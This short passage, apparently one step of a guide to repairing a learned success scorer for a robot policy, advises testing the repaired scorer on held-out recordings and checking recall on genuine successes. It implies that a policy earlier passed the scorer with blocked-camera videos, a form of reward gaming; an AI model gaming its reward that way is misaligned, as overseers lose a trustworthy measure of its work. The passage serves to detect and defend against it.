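5. Repeat the offline tests on episodes from the new policy. Use different recordings for the repair and for the test, as a scorer that has learned from ten blocked-camera videos may recognise only those ten. Check recall on new successes as well, in case the repaired scorer now rejects too much.
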